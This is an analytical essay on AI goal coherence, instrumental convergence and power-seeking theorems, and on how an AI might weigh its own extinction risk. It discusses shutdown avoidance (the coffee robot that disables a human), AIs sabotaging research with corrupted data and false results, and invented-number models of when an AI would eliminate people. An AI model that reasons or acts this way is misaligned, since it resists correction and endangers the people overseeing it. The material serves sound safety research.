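In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster with size than their variance did. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

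Averaging several of o4-mini's attempts at the science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. An AI acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In an accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

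### What the measure leaves out

RobertM objected that this kind of incoherence differs greatly from what most people mean by the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it was almost always right, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments, and that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it doesn't show how a capable system with the wrong aims would behave.

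Suppose the prime-number AI extends its list for a century and makes one random arithmetical slip a year. All its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1, but anyone who knew its goal could predict what it was working towards for the whole century. The worry about a coherent superintelligence is mostly about how it would succeed, which a measure of its errors doesn't describe.

Commenters under RobertM's post added that AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can stay on one task for a long time, and that an AI can't solve long problems without some ability to keep its steps aimed at one goal. Multiple-choice questions hardly test this ability. The software repairs test it better, but they have a fixed target, and Hägele and colleagues accept that their method is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals.

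One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The team revised the blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But they defended their main claim, arguing that companies work to reduce the total error and do not particularly try to control how it divides into bias and variance, so it is still worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. They added that an untrained goal is less dangerous if it differs between copies of a model than if every copy shares it.

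That is a fair defence of a narrower claim, but even the result about long reasoning has another possible explanation, which the experiments don't rule out. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the answers to a question than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering them.

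### Preferences that grow more consistent

A study from 2025 points the other way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their formula treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

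P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further apart the means are, the more reliably the model picks the better outcome.

Larger models fitted the formula better. The largest had circular preferences among three outcomes less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a model that chose by tossing coins. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

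Later studies have mostly confirmed that the choices are orderly. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. The models did worst on a different condition, which requires that adding a third option not change how an agent compares the first two.

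Moral choices are less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. A single ranking of principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 had the best result, with a ranking that fitted 10 of its 12 sets.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied a stricter test to seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. All seven models broke this rule more often than random noise around one ranking could explain, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

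Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. If it uses each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time, it will pick A over B two times out of three, and likewise B over C and C over A. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, but not for judging which jokes were funnier.

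The way researchers ask the questions also makes models' preferences look more settled than they are. Mazeika and colleagues allowed only the answers A and B, and counted more decisive choices as a sign of completeness. From these choices, they inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o could also choose a neutral option, and it consistently valued lives in all countries equally. Across 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026), between 48.2 and 100 per cent of answers about stated preferences were neutral when the models could say that two options were equal or that it depended. A model may therefore have no settled preference until someone makes it choose.

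Wording also affects models' choices. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of answers choosing one of two options from 4.3 to 68.8 per cent. There is less evidence for independence than for transitivity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested independence by mixing two lotteries with a third and checking whether the model's preference stayed the same, but it first told the model to act as a money-maximiser. The test therefore shows whether a model can apply the condition on request, not whether its own preferences meet it.

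A consistent ranking may also fail to motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that a fitted ranking predicted seven models' choices about 94 per cent of the time. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they were not ignoring the promise altogether.

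These findings are compatible with *The Hot Mess of AI*. A model can rank unrelated things consistently in one-word answers and still fail in a different way each time it attempts a long programming task. So far, larger models' short choices have fit a utility function more closely, but their errors on long, hard tasks have not reliably become more consistent. Neither result shows that a more intelligent AI would have a single simple goal.

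### What a large coherence gap would mean

If a superintelligence did turn out to be far more coherent than any human, someone who knew its goal could predict its behavior better than we can predict one another's. Knowing that a man wants to finish a novel tells us little about what he will do on a given day, because he may also get tired, fall in love or take up a new hobby. The prime-number AI would have no such distractions, as long as its goal stayed the same.

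Coherence would not help someone who didn't know an AI's goal to predict its behaviour. An AI that buys electricity every day with perfect consistency may want to compute primes, heat a greenhouse or do something nobody has thought of. Watching it for longer would help predict choices like those it had already made, as the fitted rankings show. But two goals can lead to the same behaviour for years and then to different behaviour when circumstances change. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that an AI's incoherence would be visible at every stage of its development, while a coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference mattered.

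An incoherent superintelligence could still be dangerous. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that an agent could be less coherent than its rival and still overpower it, if it were intelligent enough to make up for the effort its incoherence wasted. It might choose to remain somewhat incoherent, because making its preferences consistent would take effort that it could spend on getting what it wanted.

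An observer could predict some of a coherent agent's behavior without knowing its goal, if very different goals called for the same intermediate steps.

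## Why different goals could lead to the same intermediate aims

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals unchanged, almost whatever those goals were. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives", and meant that they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom refined the idea in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. The argument needs four premises:

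1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. Certain means, such as staying in existence, would help to achieve most goals of that kind.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to see this.
4. Nothing else the agent values outweighs the benefit of those means.

The first premise is false of some possible AIs. An AI that cared only about giving the best answer to its current question, and not about what happened afterwards, would have no reason to keep itself in existence. The third premise is the most likely to hold for a superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks this way of predicting an agent becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent. He doesn't list the fourth premise separately, but he allows for it when he writes that agents would care about their survival "to some degree". Most of the dispute is about the second and fourth premises.

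Bostrom names five convergent aims: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. All five would help the prime-number AI. It can find more primes if it still exists next year, still has the goal of finding them, has thought of a better algorithm, and has faster chips and more electricity.

He thinks keeping one's goals is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself has no need to preserve any particular machine as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. He also lists exceptions, in which an AI might change its goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others inspect its code, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might also delete a part of its goal that took up a lot of storage and would almost never affect a decision.

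*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose the prime-number AI drops its goal at noon. It pursues primes until noon and has no such goal afterward, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. This argument is convincing when a goal simply lapses, but less so if engineers announce at eleven that they will install a new goal at noon, because at eleven the AI still wants primes and stopping the engineers is a way to get more of them.

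### An AI that doesn't care about the meadow

Some critics of Omohundro thought that a powerful AI would simply leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to find out when it would. Their universe consists of separate regions, and the agent acts in each region at each step. It has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. At the end, the agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

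U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every outcome there equally. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces additional ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. They prove that an agent with resources to spare can add a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to without making its overall plan worse. If its best plan elsewhere needs the extra resources, it has a reason to do so.

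Suppose the prime-number AI has a computing centre, a meadow and 100 units of energy, and needs one unit to find each prime. Covering the meadow with solar panels takes 10 units and eventually produces 100. The AI would find 100 primes if it left the meadow alone and 190 if it installed the panels, so an AI that was indifferent to the meadow would cover it. Even an AI that valued the meadow's wild flowers as much as 50 primes would do so, because the panels would let it find 90 more.

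Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that extra resources can never harm the agent. In practice, taking the meadow could lead its owner to sue. The agent in the model can also trade with others, and will do so as long as it gains more from trading than from taking what they have.

### The coffee dispute

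In September 2019, several well-known AI researchers debated on Facebook whether AI systems with different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims. Yann LeCun, who then worked there, had just published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. They said natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems don't develop that way, so an AI would have no such instinct unless someone built it in. They added that orangutans are highly intelligent and largely solitary, and that the females don't seek dominance.

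The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already answered LeCun in a *Vanity Fair* interview, saying that a machine told to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In the thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a small model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

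Suppose the reward is 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button even if p is one in a million. It does this even though Russell gave it no fear, hatred or survival instinct.

LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish people would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. If the designers subtract a penalty h for switching off the human, the robot presses the button only if p is greater than h, so even a modest penalty protects a human who is unlikely to interfere. LeCun also thought that people could correct a bad objective when problems appeared, and could build other machines to stop a rogue one. Zador pointed out that attacking humans is risky because they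 retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

Russell was right that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without an evolved drive, but LeCun and Zador were also right that this reason depends on the rest of the machine's objective. The reason can end when the task does, though some tasks, such as extending a list of primes, never end. LeCun and Zador did not show that designers would reliably get the objective right. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, Russell took this as evidence for his own side, since the company had evidently given a powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the disagreement was ultimately about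 whether people could solve the problem of wrong objectives, and how much risk of failure they would accept.

Alexander Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of the subject, later wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that everyone involved had missed the point. He thought they should have debated how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy, given the environment and their beliefs about the AI's objective.

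### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a result about "most" goals. Their agent's goal is a list of rewards, one for each of a finite number of states. The agent moves between these states, following the policy that collects the most reward over time.

Imagine an AI in a corridor. It can switch itself off for good, or it can go through a door into a hall and from there settle permanently in either the library or the workshop. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the rewards for the corridor and the hall don't matter. Suppose the three places where it can end up are worth 0, 1 and 2, in some order. There are six possible orders:

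| Off | Library | Workshop | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Switch off |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Switch off |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Door |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Door |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Door |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Door |

Going through the door is best in four cases out of six, simply because two of the three places are behind it.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once we relabel some of the states. Here, we can relabel "off" as "library". Then for any list of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning those rewards to the states favour the first action as favour the second. "Most" in the theorem refers to a count of these rearrangements of a goal, not to the probability that a real AI would have one goal or another.

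Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with the discount factor γ making later rewards count for less. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over possible goals. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one such number. The hall has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

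The majority of goals that favor avoiding shutdown grows with the number of other options. The environment in the original paper had three places to stay besides shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that avoiding shutdown there is best for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any goal. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best for perhaps only one goal in a million.

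These results are about agents that already follow the best possible policy for a given reward. Turner and colleagues left learning systems for later work. Turner has since warned against treating the rewards used in training as the goals of the trained system.

The count also depends on how we divide up the states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is the better choice under most goals. Similarly, if the AI in the corridor could choose whether to leave a red, green or blue light on when it switched itself off, there would be three ways to be off and only two ways to be on, so switching off would be the better choice under most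 rearrangements.

Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the obvious answer, that no sensible AI would care about the colour of the lamp, but he points out that accepting it means giving up on counting states. We can't decide which differences between states matter without assuming something about what the AI wants.

### What follows if its desires are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligence if we knew nothing about its desires. He calls his imaginary AI Sia. His model gives each way the world could go a random value, independently of the others and with no bias in favour of any of them. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

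For any two plans, Sia turns out to be exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first. Gallow did find three biases:

- She tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of many random values, so it is usually middling, and a middling option rarely beats several others.
- She tends to keep her desires, because a future self with different desires might choose something she now dislikes.
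- She tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, she will probably wait, since today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite.

None of these is a guarantee. In a choice between three acts, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each. A bias towards more choices can also work against survival. The draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so random desires tend to favour it, although it may kill her. Gallow found no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, and concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

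I think the best reply came from a commenter on the draft. Gallow's result compares one complete plan with another, but people who worry about instrumental convergence want to know how the best plan is likely to begin. Suppose an AI has ten moves in which to set a dial, which starts at 0. Each move can turn the dial by one notch, or the AI can use its first move on an upgrade that lets it turn the dial by up to ten notches at a time. Without the upgrade it can reach any position from −10 to 10, and with it any position from −90 to 90. If each position in the wider range is equally likely to be its favourite, the AI needs to begin with the upgrade in 160 cases out of 181.

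The commenter gave a larger example of their own, and Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in it. He said Sia would be biased towards plans that begin by gaining power, because there are more of them, but also biased against them, because their results are harder to predict. The commenter answered that one could design the example so that neither bias applied.

The case for convergence is stronger for an AI that cares only about results, as the AI with the dial and the prime-number AI do. Gallow allows for an AI that also cares about how it gets those results. Such an AI might dislike the upgrade itself, or the time it takes away from its calculations.

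### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney defines power by what an agent could bring about, including gambles between outcomes, rather than by counting states. One position gives at least as much power as another if the agent could bring about everything it could from the other position. Surviving usually gives an agent at least as much power as being destroyed, because a surviving agent can generally get the same result by doing nothing. Having free information also gives it at least as much power as not having it, because the agent can ignore the information.

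He proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely than not to choose a position that adds to its possibilities in this way. If the position expands those possibilities in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is certain to prefer it and will accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict what a random agent will probably do. Suppose a draw will send a traveller to one of ten cities. She can either rule out one city, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one city three times as likely as each of the others. If she would be happy anywhere except Paris, ruling out Paris makes her certain to be happy, while the second option gives her an 11/12 chance. If she would be happy only in Paris, the first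 option gives her a 1/9 chance and the second a 1/4 chance. Which option gives her more power therefore depends on where she would be happy.

Tarsney concedes that this matters less for an agent that could gain almost absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have no reason to care which kind of power it had. For nearly any goal, few positions would be better, unless the agent was already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. But Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis might reveal relatively little about the behaviour of a superintelligence that had rivals of similar strength, as governments and companies do now.

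An agent can want power without wanting to take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and no one has less power as a result. They can't all have this power if they want different toppings and are unwilling to give way.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

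- **Goal Realization.** Certain things would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow makes a similar point about effort. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he isn't trying to become one because he would rather have the time.

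Gallow argues that even if a superintelligence could make a billion pounds in a morning, we couldn't assume that the drawbacks would be small without assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want. This is logically right, but an AI that needed less time and fewer materials to get rich would at least have fewer things to object to.

A better reply to Thorstad is that an AI may lack the values that keep him from robbing the bank. The prime-number AI doesn't care about fairness or the law, so its only reasons not to rob the bank would be the risk of getting caught and the computing time it would lose. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a country can seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people abroad. But caring somewhat may not be enough, as with the AI that liked wild flowers.

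Thorstad doubts that we would end up with an AI like that. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we added enough other crimes to the list of options, such as blackmail and murder, nearly every rearrangement of the values he puts on them would favour a crime. That would not make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not set his values at random. Training wouldn't set an AI's values at random either, and Thorstad expects a superintelligence to be good enough at moral learning to avoid the worst ones.

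If he is right, we can learn little from the power-seeking theorems about the AIs people will build. But his argument depends on training going reasonably well, and he accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal from it. Power-seeking also doesn't have to be widespread among AIs to endanger humanity. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power is more than enough to worry about.

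## Whether an AI would manage the risk of its own extinction

Extinction-risk management means estimating and reducing the chance that an agent, and whatever would carry on its goals, permanently ceases to exist. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do this before any danger arrives. It could work out what might end it, how likely each threat was, and what it would have to give up to make the threat less likely.

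Managing the risk of extinction is different from having an instinct to survive. A hare runs from a fox without estimating the risk, and that instinct doesn't protect it from traffic on a new motorway.

Managing extinction risk is also different from avoiding shutdown. If the prime-number AI has ten copies, it loses little when an engineer switches one off for the weekend. It might even ask her to switch one off so that she could replace a faulty cooling pump. Another AI might resist every attempt to switch it off but never consider other threats to its existence, such as an asteroid impact.

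An AI could manage the risk of its own extinction without protecting humanity. A disease could kill every human and leave the computers running until the power failed, while a solar storm could wreck the power grid and leave nearly everyone alive. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in. An AI that ran in three data centres would be much easier to wipe out.

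### What could end an AI

Nobody has data on how often AIs go extinct, but Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have survived to estimate how high our natural extinction risk could be. If the hazard rate, the chance of extinction per year, is a constant h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of that would have been only about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

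The real risk may be far below these limits. According to estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the vast lava eruptions that have accompanied mass extinctions occur about once every 32 million years.

But these limits apply to humans, not machines. People lived through 200,000 years of solar storms without noticing, because they had no power lines. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after the worst volcanic eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago. An AI that depended on a working chip industry might not survive several years of ash and failed harvests.

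An AI could learn very little about its extinction risk from its own survival record. After ten years, it could rule out a hazard rate of 0.23 a year only as firmly as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rule out an annual rate of 1 in 87,000 for humans. They add that a machine might have to correct for survivorship bias, since an AI that had gone extinct could not look back on its record.

Human-caused disasters are probably a greater danger than natural ones. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. A much smaller war could end an AI by destroying the few factories that make its chips.

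An AI could also run out of supplies without any disaster. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and currently depend on people for all three. People could also end an AI on purpose, even if they weren't afraid of it. Salib (2024) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that once people have a better model, they are likely to stop paying to run the old one.

A rival AI might compete for the same chips and electricity. A rival can respond to defences, which makes it harder to guard against than a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike.

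### How much delay a longer life is worth

Suppose the prime-number AI finds primes at a steady pace and faces a constant extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Its expected lifetime is the inverse of that annual risk, or 10,000 years. By building shelters and spreading copies around the solar system, it could cut the risk to 1 in a million a year and raise its expected lifetime to a million years.

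If an AI that wants to find primes spends a century reducing its risk of extinction before it starts looking for them, it has about a 1 per cent chance of coming to an end during that century. The delay is still well worth it, because it raises the AI's expected time for finding primes to 990,000 years, compared with 10,000 if it starts at once.

The answer changes if the AI cares less about primes the later they come. With a discount rate d, the value of all its future work, measured in years of work done now, is

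V = 1/(h + d)

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the safety work raises V from 19.96 to 20.00, or about 0.2 per cent. Even a one-year delay would reduce V by about 5 per cent, so the AI would do better to start looking for primes right away.

The longest delay worth accepting, in order to cut the hazard rate from h₁ to h₂, is

D = ln((h₁ + d)/(h₂ + d)) / (h₁ + d)

| Discount rate | Value at h = 10⁻⁴ | Value at h = 10⁻⁶ | Longest delay worth accepting |
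|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 46,000 years |
| 0.1% | 909 | 999 | 86 years |
| 1% | 99.0 | 100.0 | just under a year |
| 5% | 19.96 | 20.00 | two weeks |

A discount rate of 0.1 per cent, which most investors would consider negligible, is enough to make the century of safety work a mistake. The discount rate is part of what the AI wants, so we can't infer it from the AI's intelligence.

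Bostrom made a similar comparison for humanity in 2003, when he considered how soon people should settle other galaxies. Every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of starlight, but galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. He was addressing utilitarians who count a life in the far future as much as a life today. He acknowledged that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry, because those people may die before they can benefit.

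In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) took up this second point of view. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This doesn't contradict his earlier argument, because in this paper he set aside the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's whole future.

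An AI could be in either position. If it valued every prime equally, no matter when or where it was found, it would be like the patient utilitarian. If it valued only the primes that its present hardware could find before wearing out in twenty years, it would be more like someone deciding whether to have the surgery.

### The danger of building a successor

An AI might also cease to exist by replacing itself with something better. Bostrom counts improving one's own thinking among the convergent aims. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can. Salib replies that the smarter AI may have different goals, and could then threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons people fear it would threaten them.

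Giving a successor the same goal isn't always enough. If an AI wants to find as many primes as possible *itself*, a successor with an exact copy of this goal would want to find them itself, and the two would compete for electricity. Salib thinks goals that refer to the agent itself are likely to be the default, because developers have to reward an AI in training for what it does, not for what anyone else does.

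Even if the AI didn't care who found the primes, its successor might learn the wrong goal. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. Similarly, the prime-number AI might want a complete list of primes in order. If it rewarded its successor for each prime added, the successor might learn to skip ahead to the primes that are easiest to find. The original AI couldn't count on undoing this, because the successor would want to keep its new goal, as Salib points out in a shorter version of his paper.

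Salib argues that an AI's decision whether to improve itself would depend on which of three abilities came first: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, or making sure a successor shared its goals. He thinks seeing the danger is the easiest, since most people can understand it, improving AI is harder, and controlling a successor's goals is the hardest, since nobody knows how to do it. If the abilities appear in that order, an AI of roughly human intelligence would understand the danger before it could do anything about it, and would put off improving itself.

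This shows that an AI would have something to lose, but not that the loss would outweigh the gain. Suppose the successor would find primes ten times as fast but has only an even chance of sharing the goal. Without discounting, and at a hazard rate of 10⁻⁴, the AI can expect 10,000 years' worth of primes if it never builds the successor and 50,000 if it builds it now. It should build the successor now if those are its only options.

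But if a century of research would raise the chance of success from 50 to 99 per cent, waiting is worth about 98,000 years of primes, nearly twice as much as going ahead. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, however, going ahead is worth about 100 and waiting about 21. So Salib's argument works best for an AI that is patient, expects to solve the problem eventually, and has no rival that would overtake it while it waits. He thinks a few AIs might be able to agree to hold back, perhaps by showing each other their code.

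Salib also predicted that AI progress would level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People currently decide whether to train the next model, and he suggested that AIs might try to stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results that lead researchers to dead ends. An AI that is cautious about improving itself might therefore be hostile to people trying to improve AI.

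### Two AIs that reach opposite conclusions about people

People could restart an AI after a disaster, but they could also switch it off or build its replacement. An AI that cared only about its own survival would have to weigh these possibilities. The following comparison uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Let q be the chance of a disaster that ends the AI and spares humans, and r the chance that the survivors then restore its work. Let t be the chance that people end or replace the AI if it leaves them alone, and c the cost of keeping them, as a share of everything the AI stands to gain in future. If these numbers are small, keeping people pays when

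qr > t + c

An AI that runs in five data centres and depends on people for repairs might see a 5 per cent chance of a solar storm or computer virus that would end it, and a 40 per cent chance that people would then bring it back. The chance that it is ended and then restored, qr, is therefore 2 per cent. If it puts the danger from people at 0.5 per cent and the burden of keeping them at 0.1 per cent, keeping them is clearly better, because 2 per cent is more than the combined 0.6 per cent. The AI would then have a reason to protect people from pandemics and nuclear war.

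An AI with the same goal might instead have its own factories, repair robots and copies on several planets. Few disasters could destroy it and spare humans, so the probability of one, q, is only 0.01 per cent. If the AI estimates a 10 per cent chance that people would then restore it, the probability that they save it, qr, is 0.001 per cent. A 0.1 per cent chance that people will build a successful rival is a hundred times greater, so this AI would be safer without them even if keeping them had no other drawback.

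The two AIs want the same thing and reason in the same way, but one would protect humanity and the other would get rid of it. Knowing that an AI manages its extinction risk is therefore not enough to predict how it would treat us. A single AI could also change how it treats us as it came to depend on people less.

The comparison leaves out the risk of trying to remove people. If an attempt had a 1 per cent chance of failing and provoking people to destroy the AI, that risk would count in favour of keeping them, and the second AI would leave them alone too. An AI that valued people for their own sake might keep them whatever the risks.

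It is also difficult for r to be high while t is low, because people who know how to rebuild an AI from nothing can probably build a different one. From the AI's point of view, the ideal caretakers could follow its repair manual but not design a competitor. The AI might try to keep people in that condition, which would keep humanity alive, but not in the way most of us would hope.

### Humans as backup

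In *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter, the Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin (2021) asks future AIs to spare us. He argues that people might be useful as workers, as sources of information or in ways that a young AI has not yet thought of. An AI that spares people can still change its mind later, but it can't bring them back once it has killed them all.

He also estimates that an AI could house all of humanity in space using less than a hundred-billionth of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner solar system. A simple home might need 10 tonnes of material per person, or about 100 billion tonnes for everyone. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, which Turchin takes to be roughly half of the available matter. He acknowledges that a fast-growing AI would have to give up much more to leave the whole Earth alone.

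He concludes that the small value of keeping people will always exceed the small value of killing them. But if keeping people takes few resources, that only makes c small. It doesn't show that qr is greater than t. The argument about irreversible choices has a similar weakness, because an AI that spares people and then loses to a rival they build can't undo the loss either.

Turchin adds that an AI can never be sure it isn't in a simulation that tests how it treats people. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, the physicist Stephen Holler objected that an AI that knew we were only code would have no compelling reason not to destroy us. Turchin estimates a chance of around 1 per cent that his letter would make an unsafe AI safer.

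*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a forum post, makes a stronger version of the case for keeping people, based on what an AI needs now. It argues that a superhuman AI would see that it depends on people for electricity and electronic parts, and would prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics for its own sake. It compares this to farmers looking after their animals.

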